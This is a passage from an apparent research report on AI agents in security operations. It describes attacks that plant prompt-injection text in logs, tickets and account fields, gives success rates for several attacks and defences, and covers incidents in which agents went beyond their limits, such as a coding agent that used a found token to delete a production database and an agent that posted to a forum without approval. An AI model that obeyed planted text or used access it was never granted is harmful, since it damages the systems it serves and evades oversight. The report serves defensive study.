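The attacker can't write every part of a record, though, since the server fills in some fields, such as the time of a request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating cloud intrusions that separates the fields the cloud provider fills in from those the outside party supplies, such as the name of a requested file. The system treats only the provider's fields as reliable enough to use in raw form when linking events.

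### Hiding an attack or provoking an action

Attackers can use planted text to hide an attack or to make the agent do something harmful. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who wants to hide a serious incident from analysts but has no account on the security platform and hasn't seen the assistant's instructions. The attacker succeeds if the assistant calls the incident harmless, leaves out important evidence, recommends closing the case or merely delays escalation.

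An attacker may also aim to use the agent's own permissions against the company. Barnes expects attackers to plant text that makes agents contain healthy systems, so his OpenSec scenarios include such text. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) tests planted instructions to add the attacker's address to a list of trusted addresses or to change a firewall.

An agent's permissions determine which of these the attacker can achieve. An attacker could use Microsoft's triage agent only to hide something, but could try to get an agent that isolates servers to take the payment server offline.

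The two aims also differ in how often the attacker has to succeed. An intrusion may set off several alerts, and to hide it the attacker must get the agent to dismiss all of them. If planted text works on a third of alerts and each attempt is independent, the chance of hiding three alerts is about 4%. An attacker who wants a harmful action needs only one success. Under the same assumption, text that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. The real difference is probably smaller, because text that works on a model once is likely to work again.

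### Which planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

- **Blunt commands** tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- **Forged authority** claims that somebody senior in the security team has already cleared the entry.
- **Imitated structure** looks like the end of the log entry, followed by a finished verdict.
- **Disguised commands** look like encoded data, in the hope of getting past a filter.

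The researchers generated artificial log entries, some of which recorded attempts to break into databases or guess passwords. Each test used 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones, and the researchers added the planted text to one field of each malicious entry. The model then gave a verdict, wrote a summary or recommended a response.

They repeated this with no defence and with three simple ones. The first put a label around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third used the labels without the filter and restricted the model's answer to a fixed set of verdicts or ready-made sentences. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks made 48 conditions.

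The table gives the share of malicious entries on which the two more successful kinds of text worked.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Verdict, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
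| Response, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Blunt commands never changed a verdict and worked on at most 15% of entries in the other two tasks. Disguised commands never worked. A company that tests its agent only with blunt commands could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

Across all 48 conditions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with labels and fixed answers. This average makes the defence look stronger than it is, because half the conditions use text that hardly ever works and that a competent attacker would avoid. For forged authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

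### Why fixed answers don't solve it

Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers prevents it from writing whatever an attacker wants, but the set has to include "benign" because most alerts are harmless. The model reads an attacker's forged note before it picks an answer, so the note can still influence the choice. A forged note can also influence which action an agent picks from a closed list.

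Forged authority worked more often with labels and fixed answers (33%) than with labels alone (15%), a difference too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has to choose between two answers, the forged claim leads it to answer "benign" more often. But elsewhere they list a third permitted answer, "suspicious", so the explanation is uncertain.

Summaries are riskier than verdicts because they can also leave information out. In one example, the model summarized an entry containing an obvious database attack as routine traffic. When imitated structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, almost none of them explicitly labeled the attack "benign". Most omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that checks summaries for a wrong label would miss this.

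A corrupted summary can also mislead whatever reads it next, even if the attacker's text is no longer there. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues tested, for example, if the summary leaves out an attack, the call that gives the verdict may receive no sign of it.

These percentages don't predict how a current SOC agent would behave. Pandey and Bhujang tested one older model, which saw artificial entries one at a time and had no tools. A real agent could look up whether anyone had really cleared the activity. But it would also read more attacker-written text and might be able to act on it. The researchers also didn't let the attacker adjust the text after a failed attempt.

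One study gives good reason to be cautious about old results, including its own. Alongside the model, it tested a simple simulator based on earlier research into prompt injection. The simulator predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero. The study's own figures could be just as far off for a model released two years later.

### False diagnoses that lead to harmful fixes

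*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, focuses on harmful actions. It describes attacks on agents that run IT operations. These agents read telemetry (the logs, measurements and records of requests that a system produces as it runs) to find the cause of a fault, then recommend or carry out a repair.

The attack has four steps:

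1. The attacker probes a company's public website to learn what software it runs, then writes a short message that gives a plausible cause for a fault and a harmful way to fix it.
2. An automated tool puts the message into web addresses, form fields and browser names, and requests pages or users that don't exist. Applications usually log such errors together with the text that caused them.
3. The errors raise an alert. In most of the experiments, more than 100 web errors within a minute were enough.
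4. The agent investigates the alert, reads the logs and finds what looks like a ready explanation.

According to the message in one run, an outdated web server was causing the errors and should be updated from a particular software source. In a real attack, the attacker would control that source and could use it to install anything. The agent accepted the diagnosis and added the server's exact version number, which it had looked up itself. This made the false explanation seem better researched than it was.

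The attacker's message offers the agent an easy way to finish repairing the fault, without telling it to abandon that task. Pasquini and colleagues compared this approach with ten common prompt injections, mostly commands to ignore instructions or play a role. None of the ten worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. In more than half of those runs, the agent detected that someone was attacking the application.

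The main experiment covered three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system), two agent designs, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent add a malicious software source, roll back to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times, for a total of 180 trials.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The paper also reports 20 failures, which would make the rate 89%, and *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, by Koetzle and Pasquini, gives 89.2%. The attack worked in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The booking system was the hardest target, at 82%, because it recorded only web addresses, and encoding them garbled the message. When the researchers gave a GPT-4.1 agent no alert and asked it to look for problems, the attack still worked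 in 11 of 15 trials.

The 90% success rate measures how often the agent settled on the attacker's fix, whether or not it carried the fix out. Another model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 trials by hand. A company that requires approval for fixes would have another chance to stop a malicious one, although the attack aims to make it look like a normal repair.

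Software that scans for prompt injection missed most of the planted messages. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean data. The messages read like technical advice and contain no obvious command, so detectors trained to find commands tend to miss them.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on SOC agents too, since these also investigate by reading logs, but didn't test any. The harmful fixes in their experiment look most like changes an endpoint hygiene agent would make. The agents they tested could also run commands on the servers, which a triage agent that only manages alerts can't do.

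### Removing the attacker's text before the model reads it

The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent sees it. Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every input it can find in the application. It then searches the logs, measurements and request records for the marker to find where an outsider could put text.

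AIOpsShield builds a template for each type of record that contained the marker, showing which parts come from the application and which from outside. A language model helps write the templates for loosely formatted logs, and the researchers advise having a person check them. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces each outside value with a neutral label. If somebody tries to sign in with a long false diagnosis as the username, the agent sees only a label such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Analysts can read the original text in the untouched logs.

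None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. To check whether removing text made the agent worse at its job, they gave a GPT-4.1 agent 12 tasks about real faults, with no attacker present, and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The test was small, and the agent failed half the time even without AIOpsShield, but the results show no sign of a large drop in performance.

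AIOpsShield can still miss text if the marker never reaches some part of the application, or if a record has no regular format for a template to match. It also can't help if the attacker has tampered with the agent's tools or with another source the agent trusts. The researchers argue that a company can find the inputs more easily than an attacker can, because it knows its own code and the attacker usually doesn't. The company keeps that advantage only if it repeats the search whenever the application changes.

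A bigger difficulty for SOC agents is that the attacker's text is often the evidence. A triage agent may need the exact web address to recognise an attack on a database, or the exact wording of an email to recognise phishing. Replacing that text with a placeholder such as "Address 7" removes the main clue. An operations agent, by contrast, can usually find out why a server has run out of memory without knowing what a visitor typed. AIOpsShield's negligible effect on performance therefore doesn't carry over to alert triage.

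*Agentic Cloud Decoys* keeps the outside text but limits its length, marks where it begins and ends, and tells the model to treat it as data. This preserves the evidence but leaves some of the risk. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, text with imitated structure still corrupted 75% of summaries despite labels and a similar warning. They also recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "benign". Software could then reject a verdict that relies only on fields an outsider can write.

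A rule like that would also strengthen AIDA, the agent Tsegai and colleagues designed, which could mistake a forged note about an approved security test for evidence of a harmless explanation. AIDA should have to confirm the test in a record that only the company's staff can edit.

### Disclosures in commercial products

Researchers have shown similar weaknesses in commercial products, though mostly in coding and operations assistants. The most relevant case is Ghostjacking, which the security company Tenet presented at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, the researchers sent a request that Cloudflare, which protects websites, correctly blocked. An AI agent later read the log entry about the blocked request and followed the instructions in the entry. It changed the records that direct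 visitors to the website so that they pointed to an address the attacker had chosen.

Tenet also demonstrated the attack on two other services. A crafted alert in Datadog's monitoring software led a coding agent to run commands and expose passwords or keys for cloud services. In Sentry, which collects software error reports, planted text influenced a fix that one AI system wrote. A separate coding agent then trusted that fix.

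Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the technique worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the set-up that Cloudflare recommends. The figure comes from Tenet and covers only that set-up. PointGuard AI, which sells controls for AI agents, warns against applying the result to other models and notes that all the demonstrations took place in a laboratory. Still, Claude Code in August 2026 presumably ran on a much newer model than those in the two academic papers, so the result suggests that better models haven't removed the problem.

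Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes an earlier attack in which Tenet researchers sent fake error reports to Sentry, which accepts reports from anyone who knows a project's public identifier. By 17 June 2026, they had found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers. Hackread reports that AI agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This shows that agents outside a test environment can act on text from strangers, but the figure doesn't count criminal attacks.

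Vendors have confirmed and fixed some flaws. In April 2026, Grafana, which makes dashboards for monitoring systems, worked with Noma Security to validate a finding about its AI assistant and released a fix, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Grafana and Noma disagree about how serious the flaw was. Grafana's security chief told SecurityWeek that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant warned about them. If he is right, the assistant detected the planted text, as Pasquini's agents often did with ordinary injections.

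PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* reports a simpler flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. OpenClaw logged browser names and similar text from outsiders without filtering it. A version released in February 2026 cleans and shortens these values before logging them.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) showed that text in a log could steer Google's assistant for explaining logs. An attacker could, for example, use the flaw to show the user a convincing phishing link. Google has fixed the flaw.

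None of these cases involved an agent sold specifically for alert triage, identity cleanup or endpoint maintenance. That is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because customers often can't test them freely and vendors publish little about their security. Koutidis and colleagues note that published work on Microsoft's Guided Response, which uses AI to steer incident response, doesn't report how well it withstands data manipulated by an attacker. Ghostjacking was possible because an agent read text from outsiders and had permission to change something, and many SOCs have agents with the same access.

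### Account names, device names and tickets

Identity and endpoint agents read less text from outsiders than triage agents do. An outsider can add text to a web log with one request, but usually needs an account or a device inside the company to change what identity and endpoint agents read. An intruder who already has such access can use planted text to keep it.

Suppose an intruder takes over a departed contractor's account and can edit its profile. They add a note saying that the account runs the yearly payroll job and that nobody should disable it. A cautious agent ought to leave payroll accounts alone, so the intruder is exploiting a sensible precaution. The intruder could also try to get an account removed, for example by describing a colleague's account as a duplicate.

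Pasquini's attack suggests that a false explanation like this would be more dangerous than a blunt command, but no study described here has tried it on a cleanup agent. The agent can also check better evidence than the note. Personnel records show when the contract ended, and the identity provider records each sign-in itself. An intruder could create recent sign-ins by using the account but usually couldn't change the personnel records.

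Removing outside text may therefore suit identity cleanup better than alert triage. An agent could often judge whether an account is unused without reading its name or profile, because that depends mostly on dates and permissions. But names sometimes contain useful warnings, such as "break-glass" or "payroll". A company that hides names should keep these warnings in a separate field that only administrators can edit.

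Device names leave less room for persuasion because a Windows computer name traditionally has at most 15 characters, too few for a plausible diagnosis. Error messages, program descriptions and file names can be much longer, and an intruder who controls a laptop may be able to change all of them. The intruder could also falsify the list of installed software, so that a flaw appears already fixed to an endpoint hygiene agent. This would deceive ordinary patching software too, because it relies on false data rather than instructions.

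Tickets are probably the hardest case. A log entry shouldn't contain instructions, so an agent can learn to distrust any that appear there. But a ticket is normally a request, such as to restore a colleague's access or remove a program, so the agent can't do its job if it ignores the instructions or a filter removes them. Agentjacking is the closest evidence, since error reports resemble tickets and the coding agents treated them as work to do.

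Before acting on a ticket, the agent has to know who sent it and whether that person is authorized to make the request. An employee's signed-in account is better evidence of identity than a name at the bottom of an email, although an intruder may have stolen the account. If a ticket asks the agent to disable the finance director's account, the agent should check the identity system for approval and ignore any claim of approval in the ticket.

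## What past failures show about damage and recovery

Automated changes to live systems can do serious damage even without an attack. Companies have published detailed accounts of such failures, but nearly all involve conventional software. A limited search of news reports and company statements found no confirmed case of an AI agent for alert triage, identity cleanup or endpoint maintenance itself causing damage in production.

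The lack of public reports is weak evidence that the agents are safe. If only about one SOC in six lets AI take any action by itself, as Prophet's survey suggests, there have been few opportunities for a public failure. Small failures also tend to stay private, since an employee who gets a wrongly isolated laptop back within the hour has no reason to tell a journalist. Investigators who find an intruder months later may never trace the missed detection back to the agent that closed the alert.

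Companies often explain even large outages too briefly to show whether an AI agent was involved. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* covers a series of outages in late 2026. Microsoft blamed a network change that exposed an older defect, JPMorgan Chase a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The article mentions no AI agent among the causes, but "an internal update" would be accurate whether a person or an agent had made it.

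Some reports of agent failures are also unreliable. Several websites have reported as news that a monitoring agent caused a four-hour outage overnight. *Your AI Agent Did Everything Right. Then It Caused a Four-Hour Outage* (Finley, 2026) introduces the story as a "scenario", and no company appears to have confirmed it.

The closest precedents are conventional automation that updated machines, blocked accounts or deleted old data, and AI coding agents with access to production.

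### An update that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's endpoint software, the Falcon sensor, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the program go out in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules are meant to reach machines quickly, and in July 2024 CrowdStrike sent them out without a staged rollout.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field, and the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Because part of the sensor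 runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

Several checks failed to catch the mistake. The program that validates new rules assumed the sensor would supply all 21 values. The automated tests always used a wildcard in the last field. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), staff also trusted the update because the rule type had passed a stress test in March and four earlier rules had worked.

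CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that connected afterwards but didn't fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online after about six days and roughly 99% after eleven. The 99% figure is close to full recovery, since the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Both figures are percentages of all sensors online before the update, including any that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline after six days may have been well above 3%.

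### A false warning that locked people out

In April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which should only have forced some people to sign in again. But the cancellation also triggered Entra alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. Entra then locked users out if their organization's sign-in policy blocked high-risk accounts.

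Microsoft's support staff gave customers that explanation, as quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that Microsoft had sent the alerts by mistake (*A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, 2025). Many administrators instead blamed the launch of MACE Credential Revocation, an Entra component that distributes warnings about leaked passwords. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* reports, from its author's audit log, that MACE arrived at 05:00 UTC on Saturday 19 April and invalidated the author's own sign-in about a minute later. Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday. The two explanations could both be right if Microsoft used MACE to cancel the tokens, but the difference in dates remains unexplained.

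Other evidence contradicted the alerts. According to a BleepingComputer report reposted by Wancore, the locked accounts had no suspicious sign-ins, used a second factor and didn't appear in a public database of leaked credentials. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) adds that Entra even flagged people who sign in without a password. An analyst who saw all this would probably have suspected a false alarm, but the policies acted on the risk rating alone.

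Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many accounts the incident affected. One administrator claimed on Reddit that a third of their company's accounts were locked, and a security provider claimed to have received more than 20,000 notifications overnight. Nobody has verified either claim. In the tenant that Office 365 IT Pros describes, Entra blocked a single account.

Administrators could restore access by resetting a password or marking a user as safe. This is quick for one person, but Petri advises checking when each user's risk rating last changed and clearing only the accounts this incident affected. Clearing every flagged account at once could let a real intruder back in. No overall recovery time is public. The lockouts fell on a holiday weekend, when fewer people needed to sign in.

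### Clean-up jobs that deleted things still in use

In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, set out to remove an old app from its customers' sites. A site holds everything a customer has with Atlassian, including products, users and permissions. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the old apps. The deletion tool accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without a warning.

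Atlassian (2022) explains why three safeguards missed the error. Colleagues reviewed the script but checked which deletion tool it called and how, not the list of identifiers. A rehearsal in a test environment couldn't reveal the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. The first run on live systems, which covered only 30 sites, worked correctly because its list dated from before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers.

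The next run deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the run began. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had nearly 600 left. Atlassian didn't connect the report to the script until 08:53, almost an hour after the script had finished.

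Atlassian had backups and lost no more than five minutes of most customers' data, yet the last customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. Its engineers knew how to restore one site but had no way to restore hundreds together. At first they created a new site with a new identifier for each deleted one, then had to replace the old identifier wherever another system had stored it. This took around 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. They later reused the old identifiers, which cut the time to about 12 hours per site.

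The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian couldn't reach many of the affected customers. The customers couldn't use Atlassian's support form either, because it required the address of a working site.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a clean-up failure of its own in October 2025. It concerned DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a service's name into a network address. For DynamoDB, a database service, one program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses the directory should list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how they interfered with each other:

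1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main directory entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it didn't repeat it.
4. The faster Enactor started a routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force.

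The directory entry was now empty, so nothing could connect to DynamoDB through its main address in AWS's largest region. The missing plan also prevented the Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

AWS engineers restored the service that failed first in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole outage lasted about 14 and a half. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost track of its physical servers and was overwhelmed when it tried to register them all again. AWS had no established procedure for fixing this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because new machines hadn't yet received their network settings, and engineers had to turn off part of the automation to bring the equipment back. A security agent that isolates healthy servers during an attack would make the same kind of mistake.

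AWS does not say how many customers the outage affected. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that it affected thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat.

### AI agents with access to production

The clearest case of an AI agent damaging a live system comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a test environment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume.

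The agent deleted the volume using a token it had found on a developer's machine. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the token was long-lived and applied to the whole account, so it was not confined to the test environment. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its web dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately.

Crane puts part of the blame on Railway because the interface didn't require confirmation. Abdelwahab replies on Railway's blog that the interface worked as automated scripts have always relied on it to, and that the agent bypassed newer safeguards by using an old route. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

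Railway eventually recovered the data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that PocketOS's systems were offline for more than 30 hours. Crane may have given that figure before the recovery was complete, in which case the outage lasted longer.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. This fits the facts, but the record of the agent's requests is better evidence, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and may just produce a plausible story.

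The role of AI in a December 2025 outage at AWS is disputed. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* describes a Financial Times report in which four sources claimed that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, fix a problem without supervision. According to the sources, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

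Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It says the event affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

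Both accounts may be largely true. An agent can't delete an environment unless its role allows it, and an engineer with the same excessive role might have chosen a less destructive fix. Outsiders can't resolve the question without Kiro's logs. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production, which would reduce the risk whichever account is right.

The case also shows that such an event can easily stay hidden, because no customer complained and the public learned of it from a newspaper. Companies have a reputation to protect when AI is involved. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* describes Amazon's public reply as unusual. In a later dispute over outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one recent incident involved AI tools but denied that AI was the cause.

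An agent that changes nothing can still contribute to a failure. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent about a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer to a forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that engineers could then see sensitive company and user data without authorisation for almost two hours. Meta says nobody mishandled user data and the agent only answered a question.

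### How the damage compares with the recovery

| Failure | Trigger | Permission used | Missing check | Affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, April 2022 | A list of sites in place of a list of apps | Delete customer sites | What each identifier referred to | 775 customers | 3 to 14 days |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A rule that needed a value the sensor lacked | Send rules to every sensor | A test of the last field; a staged rollout | 8.5 million devices | Over 97% of sensors online after 6 days, about 99% after 11 |
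| Entra, April 2025 | False warnings of leaked passwords | Raise a user's risk rating; block risky users | Other evidence of a leak | No total published | No total published |
| AWS, October 2025 | An old plan overwrote a new one, and a clean-up deleted it | Replace and delete live DNS plans | A repeat of the check just before the change | Thousands of sites and apps | Under 3 hours for DynamoDB, 14.5 for the whole event |
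| Kiro, December 2025 (disputed) | The agent's choice of repair, or an engineer's error | A role broader than intended | A colleague's review | One service in one region | 13 hours according to the Financial Times; "brief" according to Amazon |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A mismatched credential in a test environment | A token for the whole account | Whether the volume was in live use | One company and its customers | More than 30 hours |

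Companies write long post-mortems mostly about large failures, so these cases can't show how often automation goes wrong or whether AI agents fail more often than scripts. They are better evidence about what makes recovery slow.

Reversing the original mistake often took less time than recovering from its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew its rule in 78 minutes, but most of the recovery time was spent on machines that had already crashed. At AWS, more than four-fifths of the event came after engineers had repaired the directory entry. A company that bases W, the cost of a wrong containment in the earlier formula, on the time needed to reverse the action will therefore set it far too low for servers and shared services. For a single blocked account, that estimate may be about right, as the Entra lockouts suggest.

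Several failures also damaged the means of recovery. Atlassian lost its customers' contact details, PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and AWS customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. An agent could also hinder recovery by making a wrong change to a firewall or sign-in policy.

### Lessons that apply to language-model agents

A good record can be misleading if it doesn't include the kind of case that fails. CrowdStrike's four earlier rules never used the last field, and Atlassian's 30 successful deletions never used the wrong list. An identity cleanup agent could correctly disable hundreds of departed contractors' accounts before it encounters an account that payroll uses once a year. Thirty successes would be modest evidence even if the cases were all alike. A process that fails on one site in 20 has about a one-in-five chance of handling 30 sites without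 an error, and would then be expected to fail on about 44 of the next 883. Zeltser's idea that agents should earn autonomy works only if the trial period includes the difficult cases.

The AWS failure shows the risk of a delay between a check and an action. Suppose an agent finds on Monday that a contractor's account is unused, and a manager approves its removal on Friday. If the contractor started a new project on Wednesday, the agent disables an account the contractor now needs, even though its evidence was correct on Monday. Waiting for approval makes this more likely, so the agent should recheck the sign-in record immediately before it acts.

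Speed matters as much with a model as with a script. Atlassian had time to stop most of its deletions after the first complaint, but nobody knew what to stop. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, which left no time to intervene. The AWS engineers plan to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. The same reasoning applies to how many machines an agent can isolate.

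A model might also have prevented some of these failures by looking up what Atlassian's identifiers referred to, or by noticing that Entra was reporting leaked passwords for people who had none. The fixed rules did neither. But the PocketOS agent could have looked up which environment its volume belonged to and, by its own account, didn't. Like the agents in ALERT-BENCH that closed alerts after finding nothing, it acted before it had the evidence that would have changed its decision.

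### Where the comparison breaks down

Conventional software is easier to repair after a failure than an AI agent. CrowdStrike's engineers found the mismatch, corrected the number of values and added a check, so the company could claim that the same crash was "now incapable of recurring". Railway could make deletions reversible, but the model could still guess wrongly elsewhere. A new instruction to check first may make such guesses rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

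A script also uses only the credentials and commands that its programmers put into it. Atlassian's script had far too much power, but an engineer could see this by reading it. The PocketOS agent searched for a way to finish its task and found a token that nobody had intended for that purpose. A list of the permissions a company has given an agent therefore doesn't cover everything the agent can do if it can reach other credentials.

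An agent that one company runs may not cause damage on the scale of the CrowdStrike crash, since it can reach only that company's machines. A vendor that changes the model behind all its customers' agents is closer to CrowdStrike's position. Even then, the agents probably wouldn't all fail in the same way at the same moment, because each sees different data. Fewer customers might suffer at once, but it would take longer to recognise that the scattered mistakes came from one fault.

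All six failures in the table were interruptions that people could notice, although Atlassian's monitoring didn't detect the one there and Amazon's customers didn't complain. None involved automation closing an alert about a real attack as harmless. An intruder missed in this way has good reason to keep the system running normally, so these recovery times can't be used to estimate how long a missed attack would last.

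## Whether human approval catches wrong actions

Atlassian's staff approved a script without checking its list of targets, and the script deleted 883 customer sites. Approval of an AI agent's actions also stops only the mistakes that the approver notices. The share of mistakes that an approver catches is c in the formula for when to act without approval.

### When a person can step in

An agent that needs approval proposes an action and waits for an answer, so an absent approver can leave an attack running. But if nobody can undo the action, such as wiping a laptop that has no backup, a person has to catch any mistake before the agent acts.

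A company can instead have the agent announce an action and carry it out after ten minutes unless somebody stops it. This limits the delay when everyone is busy, but it protects the company only while somebody is watching. If nobody is watching overnight, the wait may only give an attacker ten more minutes.

Reviewing an action afterwards does not delay it. For example, the agent can isolate a laptop at once, and an analyst can check the decision later and release the laptop if the agent was wrong. This works when the company can undo the action before it does much harm. It works less well when the agent wrongly closes an alert, because an intruder can continue the attack until the review.

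A company may move from one form of oversight to another as it gains confidence. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which analysts at first reviewed every alert that an AI assistant flagged. Later they only supervised its routine classifications, and eventually it could isolate endpoints by itself under set rules. The analysts relaxed their oversight because the assistant was rarely wrong, but people who rarely see mistakes may also stop checking for them.

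### What an approver has to see

To judge a request, an approver needs to know the exact action, its target, the evidence for it and how to undo it. If an agent asks to "contain the threat on FIN-07", a tired analyst might well agree. A better request would be to disconnect FIN-07, the payroll server, from the network, with the log entries that led to the request attached. It would also include a note that an analyst can reconnect the server in a minute but that today's payroll run would have to start again.

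Many approval prompts for AI agents show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file-handling problems with AI agents, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A closed list of actions makes requests easier to understand, since "isolate FIN-07" can mean only one thing.

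The approver also needs the original evidence because the agent's summary may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details.

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant for a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. The assistant could look things up and draft a report but couldn't change anything. When analysts used it on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. They used it more once it presented evidence in the form they would have gathered by hand, including screenshots of each lookup, which suggests that they want evidence they can check quickly. The researchers didn't count the errors that analysts caught, so the study doesn't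 show how well analysts checked the evidence.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a small experiment on how an AI's explanation affects the reviewer's decision. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts that came with an AI recommendation.

| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
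|---|---|---|
| A confidence level | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
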